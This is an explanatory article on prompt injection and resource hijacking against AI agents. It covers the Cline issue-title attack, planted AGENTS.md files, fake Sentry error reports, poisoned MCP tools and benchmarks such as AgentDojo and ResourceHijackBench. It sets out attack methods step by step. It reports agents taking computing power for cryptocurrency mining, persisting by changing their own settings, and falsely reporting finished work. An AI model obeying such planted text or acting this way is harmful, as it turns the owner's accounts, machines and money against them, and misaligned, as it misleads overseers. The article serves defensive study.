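# Prompt injection and unauthorised tool use by AI agents, including resource hijacking

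## How an AI agent comes to obey text its user did not write

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. The attacker writes text that makes the model follow instructions its user or developer did not intend. Against a chatbot, the usual result is a wrong or embarrassing answer. The harm can be greater with an AI agent, a language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions, carrying them out through other software and reading the results. The attacker's text can lead an agent to install a program, transfer money or rent a computer. The problem is at least four years old and still unsolved. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, a researcher with the software-security non-profit OWASP, called it an "unresolved problem" at a conference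 in June 2026.

### The loop

The model only takes in text and puts out text. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, does everything else, including passing it text, running its tool calls and enforcing any rules. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents work in much the same way.

Suppose a user asks Codex to add a diagram to a project's documentation. The harness assembles a prompt, which is all the text the model will receive. It contains the developer's general instructions, a list of available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and, at the end, the user's request. Software converts the prompt into tokens, numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. The model then produces either a final answer to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to do something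 such as read a file, run a command or fetch a web page. The harness carries out any tool call, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer, and a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

Each new prompt contains the whole of the previous one, so a sentence the agent read on a web page at step three is still in the prompt at step forty, unless the harness has condensed the conversation to save room.

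Some tools ship with the harness. Others come from outside, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets agents discover and call outside tools. The model reads a description of each tool, so even the tool list can contain text written by a stranger. Codex runs its own command tool in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks a program can reach, but Bolin notes that this sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, which have to supply their own safeguards.

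An agent's permissions determine what it can do, and it gets most of them from the person it works for. It uses that person's files, logged-in accounts and payment details, within any limits set by the deployer (the person or organisation that puts the agent to work). *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says that the potential damage from any failure grows with the trust and permissions the user has granted.

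### One stream of text, and why databases are different

In September 2022 Riley Goodside, who was experimenting with OpenAI's model GPT-3, instructed it to translate a sentence into French. The sentence told the model to print a taunt instead, and it did. It did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks. Willison (2022) identified this as a security flaw in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and named it after SQL injection, an older attack. Preamble had already reported the flaw privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, according to its paper *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*, and Willison (2025) credits a Twitter user with coining the term ten days after that report.

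Programs use a language called SQL to query databases. A careless programmer builds a query by pasting a visitor's web form entry into the middle of a command. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL, the database runs it. A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends the command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately, so the database treats that text only as a value to look up.

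Willison hoped in 2022 that language models might get something similar, with separate slots for instructions and data. By April 2023 he had added a note to the post saying this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current designs.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) took up the comparison in December 2025 and rejected it. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, argues that the parameterised query works because a database really does have two kinds of thing inside it. Instructions are what the engine does, and data is what it stores or looks up. Inside a language model there is only the next token. He gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score a CV. If the candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, that line reaches the model in the same form as the recruiter's own request. Developers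 can train the model to give priority to some text, or mark the rest as data, but in his view these measures lay a distinction over a technology that does not have one. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully curable in the way SQL injection is. (SQL injection has not gone away either. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency were still warning manufacturers about it in 2024. But it survives because programmers neglect a remedy that exists.)

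This argument from how the models work is not a proof, and it leaves out the role labels that developers rely on. Harnesses label each part of the prompt with a role, such as system, user or tool, and developers train models to rank those roles. A model should treat text under the tool label as information, never as instructions. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models rely on these labels in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role labels and trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity to tell which label a passage carried. Only the label varied, so the classifiers could learn nothing else. Then they put text that sounded like a user under the tool label. If the models had relied on the labels, the classifiers should have given this text a near-zero probability of being user text. On three of the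 models the probability was between 79 and 88 per cent, which shows that the models were identifying who was speaking far more by style than by label.

The same paper shows that this does not make every attack succeed. The researchers gave agents a web page to summarise and planted in it a plain command to upload a private file. All but one of the models complied in 0 to 2 per cent of attempts, and the other complied in 26 per cent. A version that exploited the confusion over roles raised the rates to between 56 and 70 per cent. So training makes the error rarer, at least for attacks of a familiar kind, but it does not rule the error out, whereas a parameterised query guarantees that a database will not treat data as a command. Much of the disagreement over defences is about whether a low enough failure rate is acceptable.

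### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when it misuses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler, the program that turns written code into something the machine can run, had permission to write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. Billing records were in the same folder. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave it to the compiler as the place to put debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write there, found that it could, and let it overwrite the billing records.

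No step had broken a rule. Hardy thought the problem was that the compiler ran with both its own authority and its user's, and had no way to keep them apart. He proposed requiring the user to give the compiler a capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The user had no such token for the billing file, so the request would have failed.

An agent that reads a stranger's email while logged in to its user's accounts is in a similar position to the compiler, though David C thinks the agent's is worse. He calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". An engineer could attach the right authority to each place where the compiler wrote a file, but a model doesn't follow the user in one place and read web pages in another. David C advises assuming that an attacker who can inject text has direct access to every tool the agent can call, and asking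 what the worst outcome would then be. This is the right assumption for deciding what an agent should be able to access, because the attacker chooses the wording and can keep trying, though it may be too pessimistic for an agent that resists most plain injections.

### When the text comes from a stranger

In the 2022 examples, the attacker typed the text into the application directly. This is direct prompt injection, and the victim is the application's developer. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described the indirect form, in which the attacker places the text in content that the model retrieves while working for someone else. The attacker does not need access to the victim's system. They can publish a web page, send an email or write a comment in shared code, and wait for the model to read it. Retrieved content that neither the user nor the developer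 wrote is untrusted content.

Greshake and colleagues tested the attack on mock applications that could search, read and send email, and keep notes, and on two real products, Microsoft's Bing Chat and the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot. Invisible instructions on a web page steered Bing Chat. The chat window blocked some text when a user typed it but not when it came from a web page. The effect often lasted for the rest of the session, and in a mock application with a memory, the planted text carried over to the next session. Copilot was harder to influence, and the injections were much less effective inside larger programs. These demonstrations used prepared content, so they showed that the attack was possible but gave little evidence of how often it would work.

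The paper also classifies the possible harms. Its intrusion category includes an attacker's control over when and how a model calls other software. Its availability category includes text that gives the model a slow background task to increase its computation. Both were mostly future risks in 2023, when few models could take actions.

### What prompt injection is not

Prompt injection, as Willison (2024) defines it, requires an application to join trusted text to untrusted text. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces this definition. Willison objected to the common use of the term for jailbreaking, which is the attempt to get round a model's safety training, usually so that it will produce something its maker forbids. An attacker can combine the two, as Greshake and colleagues did. The difference matters in practice because a jailbreak is aimed at output the model should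 refuse to anyone, while an injected instruction may be for an ordinary action, such as sending an email or installing a package, that is wrong only because of who is asking. Safety training that looks for harmful content will not catch an instruction of that kind.

An agent can also overstep when nobody has manipulated it. The Frontier Model Forum notes that an agent may carry out a harmless request in a way its user never meant. In the ROME incident, an agent took computing power for cryptocurrency mining during its own training, with no planted text involved. Filters on incoming text don't help here because there is no malicious text to catch. Limits on what the agent can do work whether or not someone has manipulated it.

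Prompt injection can also leak private data or spread false information, but three other harms involve an agent's tools more directly. An attacker can get the agent to fetch and run a program its user did not want, as in the 2026 incident at the coding tool Cline. In resource hijacking, an attacker gets the agent to use computing power, accounts, quotas or authority for someone not entitled to them, without handing over the resource itself. An attacker can also run up the victim's bill for metered services, which is called denial of wallet when the bill is the purpose of the attack. One attack can do all three. For example, a cryptocurrency miner on a rented server is an unwanted program that uses the victim's computing power and adds to the victim's bill.

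### How researchers test agents

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a test bed for comparing defences that many later studies use. It simulates four workplaces, each with its own tools and dummy data, such as an inbox or a list of transactions. The researchers wrote legitimate user tasks and attacker goals for each workplace, then paired every task with every goal in the same workplace.

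| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel booking | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In each pair, the agent receives the user's task, such as paying a bill. The attacker's text appears somewhere the agent will look while doing the task and where an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as the body of an email. When the agent has finished, ordinary code checks the simulated world to see whether the bill was paid and whether money went to the attacker's account. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a second language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

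The researchers report two main numbers. The attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. The task success rate is the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes, which they measure with and without attacks. Under attack, a pair counts as a task success only if the agent finishes the user's task and does nothing for the attacker.

Neither number means much alone, since an agent that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. One defence in the 2024 tests was a classifier that stopped the agent whenever it flagged a tool result as an injection. It sharply reduced successful attacks but raised so many false alarms that the agent did worse at ordinary tasks. A low attack success rate can also reflect a lack of ability. The more capable models of 2024 were often easier to attack, partly because weaker ones could not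 finish the attacker's task even when they tried. For this reason, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains, AgentDojo also lets researchers give the agent the attacker's goal as if the user had asked for it, to see whether the agent can do it at all.

AgentDojo's 2024 scores are out of date, but its design is still in regular use. The benchmark has grown to more than 900 pairs, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers in its four environments.

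A low score on it can understate the risk, however. The checks are all or nothing. One travel goal was to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's personal details, and it scored 0 per cent even though the agent often did one of the two. A score also depends on which attacks the testers tried. Debenedetti and colleagues allow for this by counting a pair as lost if any of several attacks works on it, which comes closer to an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. Finally, the score is a rate per attempt, and an attacker who can send emails for free will make more than one. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ gets through is $1-(1-p)^n$. At 1 per cent and a hundred attempts, that is about 63 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, so the figure is only a guide.

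The biggest gap is in what AgentDojo covers. Its attackers try to make the agent use the victim's authority to send messages, move money and book rooms for them. None of the four environments gives the agent a command line or a metered computing account, so a good score is weak evidence of whether the same agent would install a stranger's program or run up its owner's cloud bill.

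## How planted text gets an agent to fetch and run a program

Coding agents often install software because most programs depend on components that other people wrote, and an install can take just one tool call. An attacker can therefore try to get a program running on someone else's machine by planting a request to install it, with a plausible reason, where an agent will read it. In the best-documented case, the request was in the title of a bug report.

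### The Cline incident

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool. Its developers keep the code on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an "issue", usually a bug report. On 21 December 2025 they added an AI agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Code, to sort incoming issues. A new issue from any account triggered the agent, and the harness copied the issue's title straight into the prompt. Sorting issues requires little more than reading and replying, but *Clinejection* (2026), by the security researcher Adnan Khan, showed that the agent could also run commands, write files and fetch web pages.

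Khan tried the attack on a copy of the project. When a title contained an instruction to install a helper package before continuing, the agent installed it in every attempt.

The sorting agent had no credentials for releasing new versions of Cline, which limited what an injection could do, as Willison points out in *6th March 2026* (2026). But GitHub keeps a cache of saved components for each project so that automated jobs don't have to download them again, and jobs with very different permissions share it. One of Cline's other jobs published a test version of the product every night, using components from the cache and its own publishing credentials. An intruder who could run commands through the sorting agent could replace the saved components with altered ones and wait for the nightly job to run them. That made the nightly job a confused deputy, much like Hardy's compiler. Its credentials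 also worked for the real product, because the sites that distribute Cline tie a credential to the publisher or the package, not to a type of release.

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026, tried three more times to reach the company, and published on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within half an hour and began replacing its credentials. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), staff then deleted the wrong token for npm, the public registry from which JavaScript developers download packages. The exposed token stayed active, although the management page staff checked listed no active tokens. On 10 February an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they had working credentials. Khan told Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked everything.

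At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the live token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. It matched the previous release except for one added instruction, which installed a second AI agent, OpenClaw, on the computer of anyone who installed Cline. The security firm StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes later (Likhith, *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, 2026), but it stayed up for about eight hours. StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time (The Hacker News, 2026). That is close to Cline's normal traffic, as Plate's *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (2026) reports 418,545 downloads in the 30 days to 17 February, an average of about 4,650 every eight hours. Developers were downloading Cline as usual, so the attacker did not have to lure anyone. Some of the 4,000 downloads will have been made by automated systems.

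Nobody has publicly identified the intruder. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, searched an archive of public GitHub activity and found that an unknown account had opened an issue with planted text on Cline's real project late on 27 January (US Eastern time), 13 days before Khan published. Khan's test copy had been public, and Bargury thinks the intruder found the method there. If so, Khan's article did not set off the attack, and an answer to the first report within three weeks would have prevented it. Bargury also thinks the intruder was a bug hunter making a point, because the same account had just probed a project where the software company New Relic invited such tests, and because the February release did so little. The evidence for the planted issue is good, but its link to the token used three weeks later is an inference, and Cline's own account describes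 only how an attacker could have obtained the token.

### Where the chain could have broken

At each step, Cline relied on something it had not checked, and changing any one of these steps would have prevented the 17 February release.

| Link | What Cline trusted | Change that would have broken the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the agent | Text from any GitHub account | Run the agent only on issues from people the project already trusts |
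| The agent's tools | The model's judgement about whose requests to follow | Give the agent no command line and no power to write files |
| The shared cache | Saved components that a less trusted job could replace | Make the release job download its components afresh |
| The nightly credentials | A test-release job with the power to publish the real product | Use a separate package name and separate credentials for test versions |
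| Revoking the token | A management page that showed no active tokens | Try the old token to see whether it still works |
| Publishing on npm | A long-lived token as proof of who was publishing | Turn off publishing by token and accept releases only from Cline's build system |

Limiting the agent to read-only tools is the most attractive change, because it takes effect early in the attack and has almost no drawbacks. Restricting who can start the agent would also have worked, but most bug reports come from strangers, and an agent that ignores them is not much use. A read-only agent might still have obeyed the planted title, and perhaps posted a foolish reply, but it could not have run a program. Khan recommended this change, and Cline has since said that any future automation of this kind will be read-only. Cline also concedes that its set-up was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub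 user shell access" (a shell is the program that runs typed commands). David C advises developers to start from that assumption.

Turning off token publishing (the last row of the table) would have protected npm users even after every other precaution had failed. Plate concluded from the registry's records that Cline had already set up the safer method, in which the build system gets a short-lived credential for each release, but had left the old tokens working.

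### How serious it was

Plate, of the security firm Endor Labs, judges the overall impact low. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and the altered release installed it without starting its background service. Plate thought the episode looked more like a prank than a serious attack. Cline found no sign that anyone had accessed users' data. The Hacker News reports that Microsoft's security researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

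Bargury objects to the official advisory's low severity rating, because whoever held the token could have published anything. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that the nightly job also held credentials for the version of Cline that runs inside code editors, which had more than five million installs, many set to update automatically. A malicious update to that version would have run on developers' machines with access to their passwords and source code.

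Plate is right about the harm done on 17 February, but that harm is a poor measure of how serious the flaw was. Cline replaced the editor credentials on 9 February, and its audit found no unauthorised editor releases. But if the intruder had taken those credentials in late January, they could have published one at any time in the nearly two weeks before the replacement.

OpenClaw is hard to call harmless when a stranger has installed it, because it can run commands, read files and browse the web. Snyk quotes the security researcher Yuval Zacharia, who observes that an attacker able to send it messages would need no malware of their own: "The agent is the implant, and plain text is the protocol." That did not happen in this case, but attackers had turned agents on their owners before. In August 2025, malicious versions of Nx, a popular developer tool, started the AI agents already on developers'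 machines with their safety prompts switched off, and used them to search for credentials.

### Why the model does not see what it installs

A package manager such as npm downloads a package and everything it depends on. It can also run a script that the package's author attached, without asking again. The model makes one tool call, which names the package. The harness passes the call to the operating system, and npm fetches the code and runs the script. Only the installer's printed output returns to the prompt, so, as Khan notes, the model has no opportunity to inspect what runs. The people who installed Cline 2.3.0 had similarly little opportunity to inspect the code.

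The model can judge only the package's name and the stated reason for installing it, and an attacker chooses both. In Khan's test, the package appeared to come from Cline's own project.

The script runs as an ordinary program with the permissions of the account that started it. It can open files or contact other computers without making a tool call, so a harness rule that checks tool calls will miss these actions. A sandbox can still restrict the script if the installation happens inside it, because the operating system applies the same limits to every program there.

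An agent could download the code and read it before installing it. That might work for one small package, but Plate points out that a project can bring in hundreds or thousands of indirect dependencies. The code is also untrusted content, so the agent can be attacked while reading it. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, argues that developers cannot stop models from confusing untrusted data with instructions, and it advises organisations not to use agents in sensitive work such as cyber defence. In the Cline case, taking the command line away from the bug-sorting agent would have been enough. An agent that writes software is harder to protect this way because it needs a command line to do its job.

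### Instruction files

Coding agents look for an instruction file in the folder where they start work. Developers use these files to tell the agent, for example, how to run a project's tests. Codex, Cursor and several other agents read AGENTS.md, while Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md. *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that since September 2026 Claude Code has also read AGENTS.md when there is no CLAUDE.md. Because agents already treat these files as instructions, a stranger who can put one in the right folder does not need to disguise data as instructions.

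In October 2026 the company Forever Security reported that its software had stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing an npm package that researchers already knew to be malicious. According to the company's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, the request to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder, written to look like ordinary engineering notes. No one could establish how the file got there.

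The evidence of a real attack is limited to one file on one machine and an installation that failed. The likely damage is also uncertain. According to *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026), the package belonged to a campaign that delivered malware to Windows computers, but the planted file relied on a Mac utility.

The rest of the evidence comes from tests. Forever Security built a web page that saved an AGENTS.md file to a visitor's Downloads folder without a click. This shows that an attacker could have delivered the file that way, but not that anyone did. David cites a check by the news site BleepingComputer in which Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking but showed a notification, while Brave asked first. For the attack to work, the user must then start an agent in the Downloads folder. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in trusted folders, but Markovic explains in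 *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) that Downloads qualifies once the user has worked there.

With the planted file in place, Codex ran the attacker's program in more than 90 per cent of attempts. In most of these, the researchers used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator instead of the malware. They ran the real package only once, on an isolated virtual machine. Before running the program, Codex changed its own settings, which apply to the whole computer, so the attacker's command would run again in later sessions, whatever folder the user opened.

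For Claude Code, the researchers wrote a different file, with instructions to route the agent's traffic through a server they controlled. This would expose the user's login token, and Claude Code complied about half the time. They found Claude much harder to fool, but the two files contained different instructions, so their success rates are not a fair comparison of the products.

Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents, and Cornelißen warns that its report is partly advertising. The report's estimate of how many people are at risk is especially doubtful. The company says in one place that about half of its customers run a coding agent inside the Downloads folder, and in another that half of the companies it measured had employees using such assistants at all. David could not check the figures.

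Codex already decides folder by folder whether to trust an instruction file, so its harness could refuse to trust instruction files in folders that websites can write to. The company is therefore too lenient on OpenAI and Anthropic when it also argues that they have nothing to patch because an agent that follows its instruction file is working as designed.

Companies also publish guidance for agents on their own websites, often in a file called llms.txt. Cynet's *1H 2026 Examination of Cyber Hostility and Operations* (2026) describes a scan of more than 6,200 web domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and technology vendors. Researchers found 120 suspect references to software packages or domains across about 8,265 of these files. One case involved a command in a file published by a vendor called Clerk. In Schneier's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted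 Code on Corporate Networks* (2026), researchers said that the command looked genuine because it was in the vendor's own file, and that the only problem was that the package's name was not registered. Whoever registers a missing name decides what the agents will install. Because the text is authentic, it contains no planted instructions for a filter to detect. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* reports that agents at large companies ran code this way, but the code was the researchers' own.

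### Error reports

Many companies use Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. Each program sends its reports to an address known as a DSN, and an outsider who finds the address can send reports there too. If a developer asks a coding agent to fix the latest errors, the agent uses a tool to fetch the reports and reads them, including any that an outsider made up.

In June 2026 the security company Tenet published an attack called "agentjacking", in which a fake bug report led a coding agent to download and run a package that Tenet controlled. According to Tenet's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026), the attack used only Sentry's public interfaces and involved no break-in. Hackread's *Agentjacking* (2026) reports that it worked in test environments with Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, on Windows and macOS and in automated cloud systems.

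Tenet also identified 2,388 organisations with exposed addresses, and agents at real companies ran its test code. This is stronger evidence than a mock-up, because the companies had set up those agents for their own work. It is not evidence of criminal use, since the code came from Tenet. Tenet refers to more than 100 agents, while Hackread and SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* (2026) refer to agents at more than 100 companies, one of them a Fortune 100 technology firm. Dividing 100 by 2,388 does not give a success rate, because some of the exposed organisations may have had no agent reading their error reports.

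Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June, and Sentry added a content filter. SC Media considers a broader fix difficult because agents treat untrusted output as commands. Sentry's filter also doesn't block outsiders' text that reaches a developer's agent through other services, such as customer support systems. Ordinary security software may not help much, because the agent, like any confused deputy, acts with an authorised user's permissions, so its actions look like that user's.

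### Tool descriptions and skills

The tool descriptions that an agent receives through MCP can also carry planted text, because each tool's supplier writes its own. The attacker offers a tool that seems useful and hides instructions in its description. *MCPTox* (2025), a benchmark for these attacks, credits Beurer-Kellner and Fischer of the security firm Invariant Labs with coining the name "tool poisoning". The attack needs only text, although a malicious tool's code can also do damage, for example by taking over the machine's processors.

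A fake error report reaches the model in a tool's output, after the tool has run. A poisoned tool description is in the prompt before the agent has called anything, so it can influence an agent that never uses the tool. A harness that screens only tool results would miss it, and earlier benchmarks such as AgentDojo don't test for it because they plant their text in those results. *MCPTox* addresses this gap with tests built on real MCP servers instead of simulated ones. Its results are evidence of how models respond to poisoned descriptions in a test bed, not of how often attackers write them.

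The evidence of real attackers is better for skills, which are folders of instructions that teach an agent a particular kind of task. Anthropic developed the format and published it as an open standard in late 2025. Users can download skills from public marketplaces. ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy* reports that attackers already use skills to push agents into malicious actions. Snyk studied marketplaces such as ClawHub and found security flaws in 36 per cent of skills. Some of these skills contained live malicious content for stealing credentials, but the 36 per cent covers flaws of every kind, so the share that attackers wrote on purpose must be smaller.

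## How an agent's computing power and accounts are put to someone else's use

An attacker who has installed a program on someone's machine still has to make it do something profitable. An AI agent already on the machine may be able to do that work, and an attacker who can get it to act on request doesn't need to steal the resources it uses. The agent may hold a key to a paid AI service, run code on graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train AI models), or post from a company's official account.

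*Beyond Direct Access* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this resource hijacking and stresses that the attacker never obtains the resource or its credentials. Suppose a company's agent has an API key, the secret string that a paid service uses to identify the company and bill it. The agent refuses to give a stranger the key, but it may well agree to run some samples through the service and report the results, which it can do without revealing the key.

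Hijacking an agent gives an attacker less control than stealing its key, because the attacker must act through the agent every time and loses access when the owner switches the agent off. Hijacking is also harder to notice, because the calls come from the usual machine with the usual key, whereas a stolen key tends to be used from unfamiliar machines.

### What an attacker can hijack

Zeng and colleagues sort an agent's resources into six categories. They take the scheme from psychology and sociology, including Hobfoll's theory that stress comes from losing resources and Bourdieu's work on forms of capital. That is why some categories have odd names and why the list includes reputation and working relationships.

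| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Machines and computing capacity | Training a stranger's model on the company's GPU |
| Condition | Credentials and permissions | Calling a paid service with the owner's API key |
| Energy | Quotas, time and budgets that run down with use | Spending a project's monthly cloud budget |
| Social and symbolic | Identity, trust and authority | Publishing a change under a maintainer's name |
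| Information and knowledge | Private code, documents and stored memory | Answering a stranger's questions from internal files |
| Interaction | Channels for reaching and coordinating people | Pushing a request through a company's approval process |

The categories overlap, since a single training job can use a machine, a permission and a budget at once. The paper also applies them inconsistently. Its instructions for ResGate, an authorisation check it proposes, put GPUs under energy and money under material. Scores for single categories are therefore rough.

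The list is still useful because it covers more than computing power. An approval from a trusted account uses almost no electricity, but it can be worth more to an attacker than a week of GPU time. At Cline, the nightly job was valuable because it had the authority to publish.

The knowledge category fits the definition least well because using knowledge is hard to separate from giving it away. An agent that answers questions from a private document reveals part of that document.

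### How ResourceHijackBench tests for it

Zeng and colleagues built ResourceHijackBench, a benchmark focused on resources that AgentDojo mostly leaves out. It has 300 scenarios, 50 per category, each with three versions of the attacker's request, for a total of 900 prompts.

A language model wrote the scenarios. For each category, the researchers gave it six starting examples and a fixed format. The model then had to supply a target resource, the resource's normal use, the attacker's goal, a cover task to make the request look routine, and the signs that the agent had used the resource. Fixed rules removed invalid and duplicate cases.

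Each test runs in its own isolated workspace. Local programs simulate the GPU, the code-hosting site or the company chat, and record what the agent does. These records are important because agents sometimes report finishing a job they never started. Software first checks the records against fixed rules, and a language model, GPT-5.5, judges the cases the rules cannot settle.

The researchers also ran a paired comparison that changed only the attacker's request and kept the resource, the attacker's goal, the tools and the environment the same. In one version, the attacker asked for the resource itself or the means to control it. In the other, the attacker asked the agent to use the resource for the attacker. All four models ran in the OpenClaw harness.

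| Model | Success when asked to hand the resource over | Success when asked to use it | Share of failed hijackings in which the agent objected on safety grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.6% | 89.6% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7.4% | 84.1% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 3.4% | 82.8% | 52.0% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 7.6% | 70.0% | 4.8% |

The gap is between 62 and 84 percentage points. These models have evidently learned to protect secrets but not to check whom they are working for. Requests to hand something over succeeded most often in the knowledge category, at 12 to 21 per cent, as one would expect if using a document is nearly the same as disclosing it.

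Caution had little to do with Gemini-3.5-Flash appearing the safest model in the table. In 83 per cent of the tests where the hijacking failed, it neither used the target resource nor clearly objected. Multiplying the last two columns shows that the four models objected on safety grounds in only about 1 to 9 per cent of all the hijacking tests.

With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the model, the attack success rate was 84.1 per cent on the OpenClaw harness and 72.3 per cent on the Codex harness. Codex did better mainly on computing capacity and identity. On credentials and permissions, both had a rate of about 92 per cent. The researchers had turned off Codex's approval requests and given it full access to the machine, so they tested it without two of its main protections.

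### Why the request looks ordinary

These agents are meant to run code on GPUs and call paid services. An agent makes much the same tool calls whether a maintainer asks it to test official code on the company's GPU or an outsider asks it to train a personal model there. The commands don't show who made the request or who benefits, so a filter that looks for malicious instructions, leaked secrets or dangerous commands won't flag the outsider's request.

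Another result from the same experiments supports this explanation. The researchers paired each attack with a legitimate task in which the owner used the same resource normally. With no added defence, OpenClaw completed 90.4 per cent of the legitimate tasks and 84.1 per cent of the hijackings. The gap would be much larger if the agent could distinguish hijackings from legitimate tasks.

In AgentDojo, the agent can compare the attacker's text with what its user wants. Each test in ResourceHijackBench is instead a single message in the user's role, which the harness passed on word for word, apparently with no separate indication of who had sent it. The agent may therefore have had no way to tell an attacker from a legitimate user, and a model trained to help its user will usually help whoever writes in that role. The high success rates are better evidence of what happens when a deployer lets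 strangers talk to an agent without checking who they are than of how easily a planted web page can fool a model.

Zeng and colleagues demonstrated this with their own agents in two live settings. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, an outside request got an agent to evaluate a set of samples through its paid model service and return the results. In a group chat on Lark, a workplace messaging application, another agent trained a model on its GPUs for someone who had no right to use them. Neither agent gave away a credential. The attack therefore works outside a simulation, but the researchers had deployed both agents and chosen their permissions, so these two successes do not show how many agents in real use are equally exposed.

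The main results have other limits. The services were stand-ins, so nothing cost money and no supplier's fraud checks could interrupt a job. A model invented the cases, and nobody knows how closely they resemble what attackers would ask for. The 900 prompts include three from each scenario, so they amount to fewer than 900 independent tests. The judging may also overcount successful attacks, because the documented procedure includes a second check of cases the judge first called safe but none of cases it called successful attacks.

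None of these limits could plausibly explain a gap of 62 points or more between two requests about the same resource in the same environment. The comparison between using a resource and handing it over is the paper's strongest result, and the absolute rates deserve less weight.

### LeechHijack: a tool that borrows the model

Zeng and colleagues believe they were the first to identify resource hijacking as a class of attack. *LeechHijack* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) had already presented a narrower version, showing how the supplier of an outside tool could draw on the language model that an agent's user pays for.

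An attacker publishes an MCP tool that works as advertised, but the text it returns to the agent occasionally includes an unrelated question. The agent treats the question as part of its task and answers it. The answer goes back to the tool's author, and the agent resumes its original work. This is indirect prompt injection through a tool result, but the injected request is harmless in itself and the tool never exceeds its permissions. The user normally gets the right answer to their own task, but pays for the computing used on both.

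The researchers tried this with four models in several agent systems. The users' tasks came from standard tests of research and reasoning, and the attacker's questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The headline success rate of 77.25 per cent is how often hijacked agents running DeepSeek-V3.1 answered the attacker's questions correctly, averaged across three set-ups. The model's published score on the exam is 87.1 per cent, so the hijacked agents were nearly as accurate as the model used directly. In the one set-up that compared all four models, the rates ranged from 43.6 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 75.6 per cent for GPT-4o.

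Each extra question used, on average, 18.62 per cent as many tokens as a normal request. This can be hard to spot on a bill because an agent's consumption varies widely from run to run, as it may take a longer route to an answer on some runs than on others. Qwen's agents averaged about 50,000 tokens on one set of tasks when left alone and about 45,000 when hijacked. Response times rose by about 3 per cent.

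The attack is an inefficient form of theft. Most of the extra tokens came from the user's own conversation, which the harness resends at every step. A victim could be charged for more than 6,000 tokens when the agent answered one exam question for the attacker, who could have bought the answer directly for far less. The attack would make economic sense only for someone with access to a large number of agents, such as the author of a popular tool.

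Zhang and colleagues also tested ways to detect the attack. Two programs that scan tools for security flaws found no meaningful difference between the altered tool and an unaltered one. The researchers then gave a separate language model the complete record of each run. It caught 96 per cent of the hijacked runs on a simple agent when asked directly about hidden attacks through tools, but only 39 per cent on a more complicated agent that used the same model. When the researchers asked more broadly whether the agent had strayed from its task and wasted resources, the model flagged almost every hijacked run but also about four in five normal ones, so such behaviour is poor evidence of an attack.

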